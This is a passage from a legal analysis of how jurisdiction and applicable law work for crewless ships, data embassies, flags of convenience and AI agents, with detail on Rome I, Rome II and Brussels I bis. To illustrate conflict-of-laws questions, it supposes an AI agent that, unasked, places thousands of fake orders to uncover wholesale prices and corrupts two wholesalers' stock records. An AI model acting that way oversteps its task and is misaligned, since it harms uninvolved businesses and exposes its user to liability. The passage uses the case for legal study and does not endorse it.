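The most troubling objection applies specifically to dynamic jurisdiction. The state best able to enforce the law is often the one with the most inspectors, the largest market or the company's headquarters. If that ability decided jurisdiction, Uganda could lose jurisdiction over a death in Entebbe because India has better laboratories. A powerful state could also use the test to justify what it wanted to do anyway. The American order of June 2026, which cut off two AI models worldwide, shows how far such a state can act beyond its borders without asking other states.

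Aviation's fixed division protects weaker states better. Uganda's veto under article 8 and its right to run the inquiry do not depend on the size of its aviation authority or on its equipment. A state without the means can choose to hand over all or part of an investigation to another state. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in 2019, Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France rather than the United States, where Boeing had built the aircraft. Ethiopia remained in charge of the investigation and published its own findings, which American investigators partly disputed.

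Dynamic jurisdiction could borrow this arrangement. The state that suffered the harm would keep the right to decide, and the better-equipped state would do the work at its request. Emergencies would still need an exception, because nobody can wait for a formal request while a ship or a drone is out of control. The exception could cover only stopping the danger and leave prosecution and penalties to the states that already had a claim.

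## Whether operators can choose their own regulator

Operators can choose which state's law applies if they can change a connecting factor, such as the place of registration. For example, a shipowner who dislikes Panama's rules for crewless ships can register in Liberia instead. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage. It is a bigger problem for AI systems than for ships with a crew, because operators can move more parts of an AI system.

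### How easily each factor moves

The table ranks five connecting factors from the easiest to move to the hardest.

| Connecting factor | What moving it takes | What slows the move |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | A change of settings, or nothing where the network moves data by itself | Laws and contracts that require local storage |
| Registration | An application, fees and new certificates | No change of flag in mid-voyage; certificates under the MASS Code lapse |
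| Control centre | An office, trained staff, a reliable connection and the flag state's approval | The survey of the ship and the new centre |
| Company seat | For the registered address, some paperwork; for the real management, moving people | Taxes, staff, investors and the home state's objections |
| Place of harm | Giving up the route or the customers | Lost income |

Servers come first because a provider can move a customer's work between countries without the customer noticing. Training a large model is harder to move because it needs thousands of scarce chips, but a provider can still choose the country before training starts. Registration comes next. A shipowner can register in another country without moving the ship, an office or any employees.

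Whether a control centre or a company's seat is easier to move depends on whether the law applies based on where the company is registered or where its people work. Opening a centre takes months, but once a ship's certificate lists centres in both Antwerp and Singapore, staff can pass control between them during a voyage. A company can change its registered address faster than it can open a centre, but its engineers and managers may stay where they were, which is apparently why China kept its claim over Manus after the company moved to Singapore.

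An operator can avoid harming people in the Netherlands only by keeping its ships and services away from them. It can still escape Dutch law this way, but it gives up the business it would have done there.

### Open registries and their record

Shipowners have long been able to choose their regulator, because open registries accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions on nationality. At the start of 2026 the three largest registers were Liberia's, with 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), Panama's with 350 million and the Marshall Islands' with 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a set of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together they hold about 45% of the world's capacity, while the largest fleets belong to owners in Greece, China and Japan. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from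 the German shipping institute ISL, reports 1.30 billion tons in the ten largest open registries and only 789 merchant ships under the Greek flag.

Critics call these registers flags of convenience and expect them to attract bad ships. Port inspections offer a test. The Paris MoU is an agreement under which 27 countries, most of them European, inspect visiting foreign ships and detain dangerous ones. It places each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a White, Grey or Black List, according to how many of its ships inspectors detained. These figures come from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), whose lists took effect on 1 July 2026:

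| Flag | Type of register | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detentions per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | National | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Netherlands | National | 2,610 | 46 | 1.8 |
| Bahamas | Open | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Greece | National | 544 | 15 | 2.8 |
| Malta | Open | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8 |
| Marshall Islands | Open | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2 |
| Liberia | Open | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4 |
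| Panama | Open | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9 |
| All ten Black List flags | Mostly open | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4 |

The five big open registries do worse than Denmark or the Netherlands, but Malta does as well as Greece, and all five are on the White List. Their combined rate of 4.1 detentions per 100 inspections is about average. The rate for all inspections was 4.18% in 2025 and 4.03% in 2024, according to a Paris MoU press release (2026).

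The worst results come from small registers. The Black List consists of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Palau, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Belize, Vanuatu, Viet Nam, Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon. Cameroon is last, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections. An owner who wants a lax register can therefore find one, although not all open registers are bad.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Inspectors focus more on ships under flags with poor records, and ships that never visit these ports are not counted. The shipping industry's own assessment is more favorable. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles that table, represents shipowners, many of whom use these flags.

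Panama's recent history shows that a ship register can improve its standing but lose ships in the process. Panama spent several years on the Grey List and was criticised for sheltering the "shadow fleet", tankers that carry oil in defiance of sanctions, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. The government removed ships, set age limits and screened applicants more strictly. Panama regained White List status in July with 338 detentions, 31 below the limit for a fleet inspected that often. Lloyd's List reported that the fleet shrank by 1.9%, and The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reported that it lost about 5% of its tonnage, apparently over different periods.

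### False flags and the 2026 guidelines

Some shipowners avoid every regulator by using a flag that no state has granted them. In the year before April 2026, 529 ships falsely flew a country's flag, and criminals had used the flags of nearly 40 states without their consent, according to PortCalls' *IMO Legal Committee approves new ship registration guidelines* (2026).

IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on ship registration at its 13 to 17 April 2026 session, and IMO presented them as the first international framework on the subject. They advise states to control by law who may register ships, check the quality of their registries' work and share information with one another. Registries should also find out who really owns a ship and verify its identity, in particular its IMO number, which stays the same when the ship's name and flag change. *IMO Legal Committee advances work on liability*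 (2026), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, adds that registries should check a ship's insurance and its classification, a private certificate of its technical condition.

The guidelines are not binding. One of the checks they recommend is comparing applicants with the UN's sanctions lists and with "relevant national sanctions". Some delegations objected that only the UN's lists have enough legal standing, according to the Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* (2026). The objection matters to open registries because a register that had to apply American or European sanctions would be enforcing another state's law.

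These measures should make it harder to obtain a flag by fraud. They do little about an owner who honestly registers a ship where the requirements are lax, since none of the published headings requires a closer connection between the ship and the state. That gap will matter more for crewless ships, because a coastguard that doubts an ordinary ship's papers can question the master, but on a crewless ship it would have only electronic records and a control centre that might not answer.

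### Flags and control centres of convenience

Owners already weigh operating costs and labour rules when they choose where to register a ship. Stępień and Rivera León predict an "autonomous flag of convenience". It would be harder to police than an ordinary one because its ships would have nobody on board.

A flag with weak labour rules saves a shipowner money mainly because there is a crew to pay. When the work moves ashore, the saving depends on where the operators work, so the owner has a reason to look for a country with low wages and few rules on working hours. Lucy Carey, who lectures in commercial law at the University of Aberdeen, raised the issue of flags of convenience for control centres at a seminar described in NUS Centre for Maritime Law's *Jurisdictional Challenges for Remote Operation Centres and Uncrewed Ships* (2025).

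Control centres of convenience could be a more serious problem than flags of convenience. A flag state that neglects its ships breaches article 94 of UNCLOS, but no article requires a host state to inspect a control centre. A careful flag state can refuse to approve a centre in a lax country, so the danger arises mainly when the flag state and the host state are both lax.

Port inspections would catch only some of the problems with a remotely operated ship. In 2025, fire safety accounted for 16.8% of the faults that Paris MoU inspectors found, and structural and electrical defects for 11.6%. Inspectors could still find these on a crewless ship. Another 10% concerned health protection, medical care and welfare, which have no equivalent on a ship with nobody aboard. An inspector on the ship cannot tell whether its operators in another country are tired or watching too many ships.

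The Paris MoU could reduce this information gap by also ranking remote operation centres. It already scores the private organisations that survey ships for flag states, using the same formula as for flags. Each ship's MASS Code certificate lists its approved centres, so when inspectors detain a ship, they could also record which centre was operating it. After a few years, the figures would show whether ships run from certain countries did worse.

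### Data centres under another state's law

Some states now offer to host a data centre without applying their own law to it. After the cyberattacks of 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites, Estonia looked for a safe place abroad for copies of its most important records. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that Estonian diplomats at first carried hard drives to the country's embassies. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy" there, a data centre that holds state records and can run essential services if the systems at home fail.

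An ordinary backup abroad is subject to the host state's courts and warrants. A treaty between Estonia and Luxembourg gives Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg diplomatic status. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa examines how far this protects the building, its contents and its communications. According to the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), the model still raises legal concerns. Because the treaty binds only the two states, Rachovitsa looks for the duties of other states in diplomatic law, humanitarian law and the principle of sovereignty.

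Estonia put its own data under its own law, so it was not looking for easier rules. Monaco opened a similar centre in Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract other countries' data, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as "sovereignty-sellers" that hope to earn money and influence by offering neutral ground. Interest in data embassies grew after drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, although the strikes are also a reason to doubt that the region is a safe host. The consultancy Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in unstable regions to have data-embassy agreements by 2029.

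Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would extend the idea to private business. The Saudi communications regulator published it in April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* describes three kinds of hub, each of which would be a data centre or a separate part of one:

- A private hub would serve a foreign government alone. Its staff, premises and data would have immunities set by an agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia.
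- An extended hub would let a foreign operator host data and services under foreign law. This also needs an agreement between the two governments, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator follows the rules.
- A virtual hub would let a service provider designate the foreign law that governs a customer's content, and that country's courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over it.

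In the first two models, a foreign government has to agree and accept responsibility. The virtual hub comes closest to an open registry, because a company chooses which country's law applies. The draft limits that choice to the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so a Dutch hospital's records could come under Dutch law but not under the law of a state with no privacy rules. A customer could get around this limit by incorporating a subsidiary in such a state and making the subsidiary the official customer.

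Customer content includes software and applications as well as data, so the wording on virtual hubs seems to cover an AI model that a customer uploads and runs. Saudi authorities could still act if they reasonably considered that hosting it might harm Saudi Arabia or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Ordinary fraud against private people would be harder to fit within those grounds. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* adds that the government could step in during emergencies and would cooperate with the customer's national authorities.

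The exclusive jurisdiction would bind only Saudi Arabia, so a hub would protect its users from Saudi law but not from the law of the place where they cause harm. For example, if a Brazilian company ran a hiring system in a virtual hub under Brazilian law and an employer used the results in Rotterdam, the EU's AI Act could still apply.

The draft also offers less security than a treaty such as Estonia's, because the Saudi Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Virtual-hub customers would then normally have 120 days to move out. That may be enough time for a company to move its files, but a government that relied on the hub during a crisis could lose it before the crisis ended.

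Saudi Arabia has not enacted the hub law, and the draft does not regulate AI systems despite its name, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. DGA Group's July survey, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), lists nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data but not the hub law. In December 2025, the cabinet did approve rules for a special economic zone for cloud computing, according to Arab News' *Saudi Cabinet approves regulatory frameworks for 4 SEZs* (2025).

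Easier access to American chips may explain part of the delay. Before the draft became public policy, analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status for foreign computers could help Saudi Arabia obtain chips that American export controls kept from it. The United States then dropped those controls, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state fund without waiting for the law.

### The case for letting operators choose

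Letting operators choose their regulator has advantages. A state that wants ships or data centres has to offer something, and owners value competent, predictable supervision. Paris MoU inspectors use the flag lists when they calculate a ship's risk, so a good flag can mean fewer inspections and less time in port. Not all owners choose the weakest regulator. ISL reports that Malta's fleet grew by 7.6% and Liberia's by 6.1% while Panama's shrank, and Malta and Liberia are both on the White List.

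Letting operators choose their regulator also lets small states specialise. The Marshall Islands could not support a large shipping industry of its own, but it can employ good surveyors and run an efficient ship register. Luxembourg has similarly become a trusted host for other governments' records. A small state could become expert in supervising control centres or testing AI systems, and operators elsewhere would benefit.

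Operators may also have good reasons to leave a jurisdiction. After the American order of June 2026 cut off access to two AI models worldwide, a Dutch bank could sensibly prefer a provider that the US government could not shut down. A rule that permanently tied every company to one regulator would leave each company's customers exposed to that regulator's mistakes.

The shipping record supports this defence only in part, because registers compete under outside supervision. Panama had a strong reason to clean up its register because foreign inspectors were detaining its ships. Owners who did not want stricter checks could still switch to another register. *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* reports that flag-hopping, or changing registers repeatedly, surged as sanctions and regulation tightened.

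Computing has much weaker checks on the choice of regulator than shipping does. A shipowner who registers in a lax country loses days in port, which costs money immediately, whereas a company that runs its software from one may lose nothing until someone proves harm. Competition between AI regulators would therefore be more likely to reward leniency than competition between ship registers, at least until buyers or foreign authorities can compare results.

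### Three ways to limit the choice

The genuine link requirement does not stop an owner from choosing a flag of convenience, because international judges read it as a state's duty to control a ship after registering it. A 1986 UN convention would have strengthened the requirement by requiring a state's nationals to take part in either owning or crewing its ships, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Even a strict requirement would do nothing about cloud services, which have no register.

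A test of real establishment is based on where a business actually operates, regardless of where it is registered. Britain tried a strict version in 1988, requiring the owners of fishing boats to be British and to live in Britain, after Spanish companies had registered boats there to use British fishing quotas. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice rejected those conditions but allowed Britain to require that the boats be directed and controlled from within the country.

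Applied to crewless ships, such a condition would require the control centre to be in the flag state. Panama could adopt it without a treaty, but would then lose owners to registers that had not, so a state has little reason to act alone. Saudi Arabia can be stricter within its own territory. It has proposed that bodies certifying compliance with its data protection law must be established in the country, and companies that need the certificate will have to accept that.

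Premises and staff numbers would be a poor test for AI companies, since a firm can run a large service with very few people. The test would have to be who can change the system or shut it down.

Duties attached to market access are the hardest to avoid because they apply wherever the operator locates its business or systems. A port can refuse a dangerous ship under any flag, and the EU can apply its AI Act to a foreign provider that sells there. The Paris MoU countries barred ships from their ports 19 times in 2025, after several years of relatively low numbers. An owner can send a barred ship to less demanding ports, but gives up trade with Europe.

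Small states have little market access to withhold, but they can make up for some of that by acting together. A ship banned under the Paris MoU loses access to ports throughout the MoU's region, so Estonia or Slovenia can enforce standards that neither could impose alone. The AI Act gives the EU's smaller members a similar advantage over foreign software companies.

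## Which connecting factor fits an AI agent with no fixed location

A ship or a drone is in one place at a time, so lawyers can identify whose waters or airspace it is in. An AI agent can run on computers in Finland and Iowa during the same task, start copies of itself and deal with firms in ten countries before its user checks on it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists cross-border supervision among the problems that better technology cannot solve, because it is hard to determine which country's law applies when agents interact across borders.

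An invented case shows the difficulty. A machine-parts dealer in Singapore tells its agent to find out what European wholesalers charge. Some wholesalers show their best prices only to customers who place an order, so the agent places thousands of orders that nobody intends to pay for, though the dealer never told it to. The orders corrupt the stock records of two wholesalers, which have to stop shipping for several days. The one in Rotterdam loses 60,000 euros and the one in Hamburg loses 40,000. The agent uses an American company's model, which runs partly in Finland and partly in Iowa.

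### The location of the servers

The agent's computers are in Finland, so Finland could switch them off. But it has little reason to decide whether a dealer in Singapore owes money to a wholesaler in Rotterdam. Neither firm chose Finland, and the software may have run there only because the data centre had spare capacity that night.

Servers are also easy to move. *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements* (Kono and Jurčys, 2015) gives the example of the Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site that courts in many countries had ordered closed or blocked. In 2012 it moved to rented cloud computers and boasted that police who traced the computers would find only encrypted disk images. A raid on a Stockholm data centre in December 2014 took the site offline, but it was back by the end of January.

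The people working on a system, like its computers, can be spread across several countries. In *AI and Private International Law*, Svantesson imagines an Italian company whose model and training data are on servers in the United States and Singapore and whose staff are in India and Nigeria. A court could look for the operation's centre of gravity, or say that training takes place in all four countries at once. Svantesson thinks there is no one true location.

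### Identity codes as a flag

A register could tie an agent to a state, much as a flag ties a ship to one. China has gone furthest. In June 2026 it published seven national standards for connecting agents, covering how they identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools (Li 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The South China Morning Post compared the agents' identity codes to digital identity cards (Cao 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). In July, officials in Beijing gave out the first codes, more than 2,000 of them, to agents in key industries. Wang and Xia (2026), reporting for the state broadcaster CCTV, describe the standards as guidance and say China plans to promote them worldwide, working with Southeast Asian countries and other regions.

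*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national identity system that was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The system ties each agent to a verified person or company without revealing who that is to websites or trading partners. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person's identity but not which agent the person runs. The State Information Center, a separate government body, can link the agent to a pseudonym but doesn't know whose it is. An investigator has to compel both agencies to find the person. Some of the authors work for bodies that help run the system, but they acknowledge that a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone.

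The agent signs its requests to services that require accountability, so a court can trace an action to an agent and then the agent to a person. He and his colleagues argue that only this kind of tracing gives a victim a legal remedy, because someone who can see everything an anonymous agent does still has nobody to sue.

In the invented case, an identity code would help the wholesalers find the dealer, but it would not be a good reason to apply the law of the state that issued it. A flag state certifies a ship's hull and master, and other states rely on that certification. An identity code shows who is behind an agent but does not certify that the agent is safe.

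Registration rules are also easier to enforce against ships than against AI agents. UNCLOS allows a ship only one flag, and a port can detain a ship without valid papers. No treaty stops a company from registering the same agent in two countries or in none, and an unregistered agent can work on any website that gives it access. Some services in the Chinese system may also accept unsigned requests. A company can also register an agent in the name of a "straw principal", which is He and colleagues' term for someone who has no real part in running it.

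Agents can also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defines "agent" to include one made by another agent, even as a copy of itself. Under the Chinese system, a sub-agent that shares its parent's connection to outside tools inherits the parent's identity. This rule covers copies inside one company's system, but not cases where an agent passes part of the job to another company's agent abroad.

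He and colleagues predict that identity systems will divide between states that meet rule-of-law conditions and states that do not. The EU, for example, favours digital wallets in which users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. In aviation, a treaty solved a similar problem by requiring states to recognise each other's certificates if they meet common standards, but no such treaty exists for agents. For now, a Dutch victim of a Chinese-registered agent would need help from the Chinese authorities to use the agent's code.

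### The user who gave the task

AI agents are not legal persons, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes, so a court needs a person or company to hold liable. The user, here the dealer, is the natural candidate because it chose to send the agent out, stood to gain from the prices and can explain what it asked for. Singapore therefore has a good claim to regulate how companies there use agents, including the permissions they grant and the records they keep.

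Singapore's law is a poorer basis for compensating the wholesalers, who had no reason to expect it to govern their losses. If the user's law always applied, a company could also run its agents from a country that rarely holds users liable.

The user can be hard to find or blame. The dealer's agent might pass the price search to a specialist firm's agent in Brazil, which hires a third agent in Kenya. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds no technical system that can attribute and divide liability between agents and the people behind them, across organisations, as fast as agents act. Without records from every firm in the chain, the Rotterdam wholesaler may see only the last agent.

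### The provider

The American provider is easier to find, and its home state can order it to correct the model for all its customers. That makes the provider's state a good choice for regulating faults in the model itself.

The model provider's home state is less suitable for judging a particular task, because the provider may not know what the agent was asked to do, such as find wholesale prices for a dealer. The model, agent software and tools may come from three companies in three countries. If someone runs the agent on a model whose weights are public, the model's developer may have no control over the agent. And if the provider's law governed every claim, the laws of a few states would determine what victims everywhere could recover.

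### The place of harm under Rome II

EU law already has a rule for the wholesalers' situation that does not depend on where the agent was. *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs private claims that do not arise from a contract, such as those for damage caused by carelessness. Courts in every member state except Denmark apply it, even when it selects the law of a country outside the EU.

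Under article 4(1), the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, regardless of where the cause arose or where any indirect consequences occur. Dutch law therefore governs the 60,000 euros lost in Rotterdam and German law the 40,000 lost in Hamburg, and the court can ignore Finland and Iowa. The preamble describes this rule as a fair balance between the two sides.

The drawback is that one mistake is governed by two countries' laws. The governing law determines who is liable, whether a person is liable for someone else's acts, what defences exist and how much the victim can recover. One country's courts might hold the dealer responsible for whatever its agent did, while the other's might require proof that the dealer was careless. The dealer could then owe full compensation to one wholesaler and nothing to the other.

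Under the exception in Article 4(2), if both sides have their habitual residence in the same country, that country's law applies. A company's habitual residence is its place of central administration, or a branch if the harm arose from the branch's work. So if an employee of the dealer starts the agent from a laptop in Bali, that does not make Indonesian law apply. If the dealer's Hamburg branch ran the agent and the false orders damaged the Hamburg firm's property at a warehouse in Poland, German law would apply instead of Polish law.

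The closer-connection clause in article 4(3) gives courts more freedom. If the whole case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, that country's law applies, and an existing contract between the parties can establish that connection. If the Rotterdam firm had traded with the dealer for years under a contract governed by Singapore law, and the agent had placed the false orders through the account opened under that contract, a court could apply Singapore law to the 60,000 euros. The Hamburg firm had no such contract, so German law would still govern its 40,000.

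Singapore law should not cover both claims just because a single instruction in Singapore caused both losses, although the dealer might argue that it should. Article 4(1) expressly disregards the country where the cause arose, and the rule would have little effect if the exception brought that country's law back whenever one event harmed several people.

The parties can also agree on which law applies after the damage has happened. Businesses can do so beforehand, but only in a freely negotiated agreement. If an agent clicks "accept" on a wholesaler's standard terms, that agreement probably doesn't qualify.

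### Damage to things that are stored elsewhere

The location of the victim's own servers can still matter. For damage to property, the preamble to Rome II points to the country where the property was damaged. If the Rotterdam firm kept its stock records in an Irish data centre, its opponent could argue that Irish law should apply because the direct damage was to the records in Ireland and the lost sales in Rotterdam were only an indirect consequence.

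That result would make little sense, since the Rotterdam firm may not know where its cloud provider keeps the files. A court could avoid it by treating the interruption of the firm's business as the direct damage, or by using the closer-connection clause. Either way, the parties would have to argue about location, which was never in doubt after the collision at sea because the wreck was on the seabed.

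Article 17 of Rome II requires the court to take account, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where the event that caused the harm occurred. In the hypothetical case, that place could be Singapore, where the dealer assigned the task, or Finland and Iowa, where the software produced the orders. Singapore is the better answer because a person there could have acted differently.

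Rome II excludes claims over privacy and defamation, so if the agent had published lies about the Rotterdam firm, each country's courts would use their own rules to decide which law applied. Copyright and trade mark claims are governed by the law of the country for which the owner claims protection.

### A claim that the agent was defective

The wholesalers might prefer to sue the American provider, which has more money than a parts dealer, and say that its agent was defective. For damage caused by a product, article 5 of Rome II sets out a series of laws to try in order:

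1. The law of the country where the victim lives or is based, if the product was marketed there.
2. Failing that, the law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was marketed there.
3. Failing that, the law of the country where the damage occurred, if it was marketed there.

If the parties share a home country, its law still takes priority, as does the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case. The provider can rely on the law of its own country if it could not reasonably foresee that anyone would market such a product in the country whose law would otherwise apply.

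The rule works well if the provider sells its agent in Germany, because German law then governs the Hamburg claim. If the provider sells the agent in Singapore but blocks European customers, German law no longer applies. The next candidate is the law of Singapore, where the dealer acquired the agent, so the Hamburg firm would have to claim under the law of a country it had nothing to do with. However, Article 5 doesn't say whose purchase counts. If only the victim's own purchase counted, none of the three laws would apply.

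The Rotterdam claim can go differently because the Netherlands, unlike Germany, is one of seven EU states bound by the 1973 Hague Convention on products liability, which takes priority over Rome II. Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, explains that under this convention the law of the place of damage applies if the victim also lives there, which leads to Dutch law. But if the provider proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen that its product would be available in the Netherlands through commercial channels, the law of its own principal place of business applies instead. Fossati adds that it is uncertain whether the convention covers software. If it doesn't, a Dutch court would use article 5 of Rome II, as a German court would.

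| Claim | Rotterdam firm, 60,000 euros | Hamburg firm, 40,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Against the dealer, with no earlier dealings | Dutch law | German law |
| Against the dealer, where the Rotterdam firm had a contract under Singapore law | Possibly Singapore law | German law |
| Against the provider, with the agent on sale in both countries | Dutch law | German law |
| Against the provider, which blocks European customers | Probably the law of the provider's American state, if the convention covers software | Singapore law, if the dealer's purchase counts |

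In the last row, two victims of the same fault could end up under the laws of two different countries, neither of them European.

By contrast, software offered freely online may count as marketed in every country, because scholars read "marketed" broadly, as offering a product to the public. Its maker could hardly claim that a user in Hamburg was unforeseeable. Fossati expects the victim's home law to apply in most cases about online AI services and thinks this could discourage companies from offering them.

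The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes defects in complex systems easier to prove. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim under it, so the wholesalers would have to rely on other rules of the law that governs their claim. The directive also has no territorial rule of its own. The AI Act can apply to a foreign provider because its system's output is used in the EU, but the directive helps a victim only if the law of a member state governs the claim under Rome II or the Hague convention. A Brazilian injured in Brazil by a French company's agent would normally have to claim under Brazilian law.

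### Which court hears the claim

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as Brussels I bis, sets rules on which court may hear a claim, mostly for defendants based in the EU. Because the dealer is in Singapore, article 6 leaves the question to each member state's own rules, and both the Netherlands and Germany let victims sue where the harm occurred. The firms would probably bring one case in each country and then have to collect the money in Singapore, which would be harder.

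If the dealer were in Lyon, article 4 would let both firms sue in France for all their losses. A French judge would still apply Dutch law to one claim and German law to the other. Under article 7, the firms could instead sue where the harmful event occurred. In the *Bier* case of 1976, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means either the place where the cause arose or the place where the damage occurred, whichever the victim prefers.

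For defective products, the Court of Justice has treated the place of manufacture as the place where the cause arose. An AI system may be made in several places. One team may develop the algorithm in Paris, another may build the software in Warsaw, and a factory in Turin may install it in a machine. Fossati suggests using the place where the provider is established, since the new directive's preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers. In a case about Volkswagen's emissions software, the court held that the damage occurred where the buyers had purchased their cars. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot that people download free of charge.

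### Contracts that agents make

Contracts are easier, because the main rule does not depend on where the deal is made. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, the parties may choose the governing law. Otherwise, a sale of goods is normally governed by the law of the seller's country, and a contract for services by the law of the provider's country. If the dealer's agent places a genuine order for bearings from the Hamburg firm, German law applies wherever the software was running.

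Under Article 6 of the Rome I Regulation, if a business directs its activities to a consumer's home country and they make a contract as a result, the law of that country applies. The business can choose another law in its terms, but the consumer keeps any protection that is compulsory under their home law. Brussels I bis lets the same consumer sue at home, even if the business is outside the EU.

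Shopping agents could unintentionally weaken this protection. Suppose a woman in Utrecht asks her agent to find the cheapest pair of a certain shoe, and it buys them from a shop in Osaka that has never tried to sell outside Japan and that she might never have found herself. The shop did not direct its business to the Netherlands, and the preamble to Rome I says that having a website accessible there isn't enough to count as doing so. Japanese law would then normally govern the sale, and she couldn't rely on the special consumer rules to sue at home. A simple remedy would be for the agent to warn her before it buys from a shop that does not sell to her country.

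Article 1 of Rome I also excludes the question of whether an agent can bind the person it acts for. The drafters were thinking of human agents such as brokers, but the exclusion also matters for software. If the Rotterdam firm treated the false orders as real and sued the dealer for the price, the court would first have to decide whether the software could commit the dealer to thousands of unwanted purchases. National rules would determine which country's law applied to that question, so a Dutch and a German court could reach different answers about the same agent.

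The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. The model law recognises contracts made by automated systems and has rules for attributing a system's actions to a person or company. It has no effect until a state adopts it, and it does not determine which country's law applies.

### Whether the rules need changing

Svantesson doubts that AI adds much that is new, because it raises questions lawyers have argued over for decades, such as where online defamation takes place and when a website targets a country. In Svantesson's view, the real problems are older, such as states that claim broad power over foreign conduct but rarely enforce each other's judgments. Svantesson would focus on "market sovereignty", which gives a state jurisdiction over online conduct if that state can effectively shut off the market the conduct relates to, with safeguards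 for cases where the state has little legitimate interest.

Others see a gap between the EU's new AI laws and its older rules on applicable law. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, warns that the gap could cause legal uncertainty and uneven enforcement, especially in product liability. Cappiello would bring the two sets of rules together or, failing that, revisit the rules on applicable law. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, notes that EU instruments already deal with most of these questions. Pinheiro's proposals are due to appear in May 2027.

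In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a special rule for AI as part of a liability regulation. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* examines that proposal and whether the existing rules are adequate without it. The EU never adopted the regulation, and the European Commission later withdrew its own proposal for a directive on AI liability. In January 2025 the Commission reported that it was difficult to say whether Rome II needed specific rules for AI, because approaches to the technology were still emerging.

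Fossati wants new rules and considers two options. The first is to apply the law of the place with the most significant impact. In the invented case this would presumably be the Netherlands, so Dutch law would also govern the Hamburg firm's claim, only because someone else had lost 20,000 euros more. Fossati prefers the second option, the law of the victim's habitual residence, which is more predictable. Each victim's claim would then fall under one law, but the incident as a whole could still fall under several.

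The invented case mostly supports Svantesson. Article 4 of Rome II determined which law governed the claims against the dealer without anyone having to locate the agent. The existing rules worked badly on two points, which need only small changes. Article 5 should not apply Singapore law to a bystander in Hamburg just because the provider chose not to sell in Germany, and the EU needs a common rule on which law decides whether software can bind its user.

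A worldwide solution is further away. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border private disputes, published *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* in January 2026. The report lists open questions about automated contracts, including how to locate the parties and which connecting factors to use when a contract doesn't specify a court or a law. It proposes more monitoring and a further report in 2027, but no treaty. The conference's staff have limited resources and give priority to digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

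The same report mentions possible connecting factors for online organisations run by code, which may have no office or director. Courts could look to where the main developers are, to a choice of law written into the code or to the country with the closest connection. These factors could also be used for an agent whose user nobody can find. But a choice of law written into the code would be a poor fit for claims by outsiders, because they never agreed to it.

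### Agents that must work out whose law applies

Some researchers want AI agents to obey the law as a human in the same position would, whether or not the law formally applies to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach. Such an agent has to determine which country's law applies before it can comply. The paper lists several possible connecting factors, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people its actions affect are. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

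It is harder to determine which law applies before an act than after it. A judge in Rotterdam knows where the damage occurred, but the dealer's agent would have had to foresee, before placing its first order, that the orders would corrupt records in Rotterdam and Hamburg. An agent that checked only Singapore law would have missed the laws under which its user could have to pay.

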